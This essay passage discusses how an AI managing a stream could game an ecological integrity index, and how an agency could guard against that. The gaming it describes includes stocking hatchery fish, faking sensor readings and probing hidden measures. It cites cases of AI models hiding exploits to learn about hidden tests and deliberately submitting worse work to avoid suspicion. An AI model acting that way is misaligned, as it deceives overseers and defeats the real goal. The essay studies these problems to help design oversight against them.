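The agency could also check the stream in ways the AI does not expect, such as counting bottom-dwelling insects or looking for young fish. Finding adult darters but no young in any year would suggest that the adults came from a hatchery. Karr noted that the ages and growth of fish can help reveal a stream's condition, though studying them in detail takes a lot of laboratory work.

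Choosing the sampling site at random would make cheating harder. In a 5-kilometer stream that is similar throughout, the AI would have to stock all fifty 100-meter stretches to be sure of the same result, which would take 5,900 fish instead of 118.

Manheim warns that people tend to work out a secret measure from the rewards they receive, so it is most useful if the agency uses it once and then changes it. An AI might also try to discover the measure. Højmark and colleagues cite a test by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. In another case they cite, an Anthropic model gained access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". An AI managing a stream might reason the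 same way and stop at an integrity score of 50 even if it could reach 60.

A hidden measure is useful only if it influences what the agency does. But if the agency retrains the AI whenever the insects decline, the insects become part of the target too.

### Checking flow and pollution directly

Stocking does not change a stream's flow, channel or pollution. If the agency measured these as well as the fish, it would see that the score had risen by ten points with no change in them to explain it. It could also reward a real repair before the fish returned.

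Purvis (2025), in *Bending the curve of biodiversity loss requires a ‘satnav’ for nature*, makes a related proposal for the whole world. The main biodiversity indicators under the 2022 global framework show only what has already happened, which Purvis compares to navigating by the rear-view mirror. He wants governments to monitor the causes of loss as well, and to use models that predict the effects of different policies.

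Such models are still weak. Purvis points out that few systematic monitoring programs go back more than 25 years, and that habitat loss, hunting and pollution have no common unit like the one climate scientists use to compare greenhouse gases. A list of causes is also likely to be incomplete, which is partly why Karr turned to fish.

An AI could also manipulate these measurements, for example by releasing clean water whenever a sensor takes a reading. It would then have to fake both the fish and water results, and with enough independent checks, repairing the stream might become the easiest way to pass. But the agency would have no simple way of knowing how many checks were enough.

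### Saying what integrity is for

Manheim traces some failures to unclear or conflicting goals, which no measure can track well. Rohwer and Marris's advice to name the specific values behind integrity could help here. The people around Station 6 might want clean water, fish for children to catch, or native species that survive without help. The hatchery fish might serve the children, but they would not improve the water or satisfy anyone who wanted a self-sustaining community.

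Specifying what a target is meant to protect can change it considerably. Bull and colleagues would limit surplus nitrogen in the soil of Dutch dairy farms to 105,000 tonnes to meet a human health standard, but to between 8,700 and 35,000 tonnes to meet ecological standards for water. An AI told only to keep nitrogen at a safe level could choose the easier limit.

People would still have to decide between these aims when they conflict, and measure each one they chose. A count of the fish children catch is as easy to inflate as Karr's index, and by the same method.

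Manheim's last option is to stop using a metric as an incentive when that use does more harm than good. The agency could then use Karr's index only for inspection, as Karr intended, and have people decide what the AI should do. But if developers trained a new version of the AI to imitate whatever had led to good inspections, the score would become a target again.
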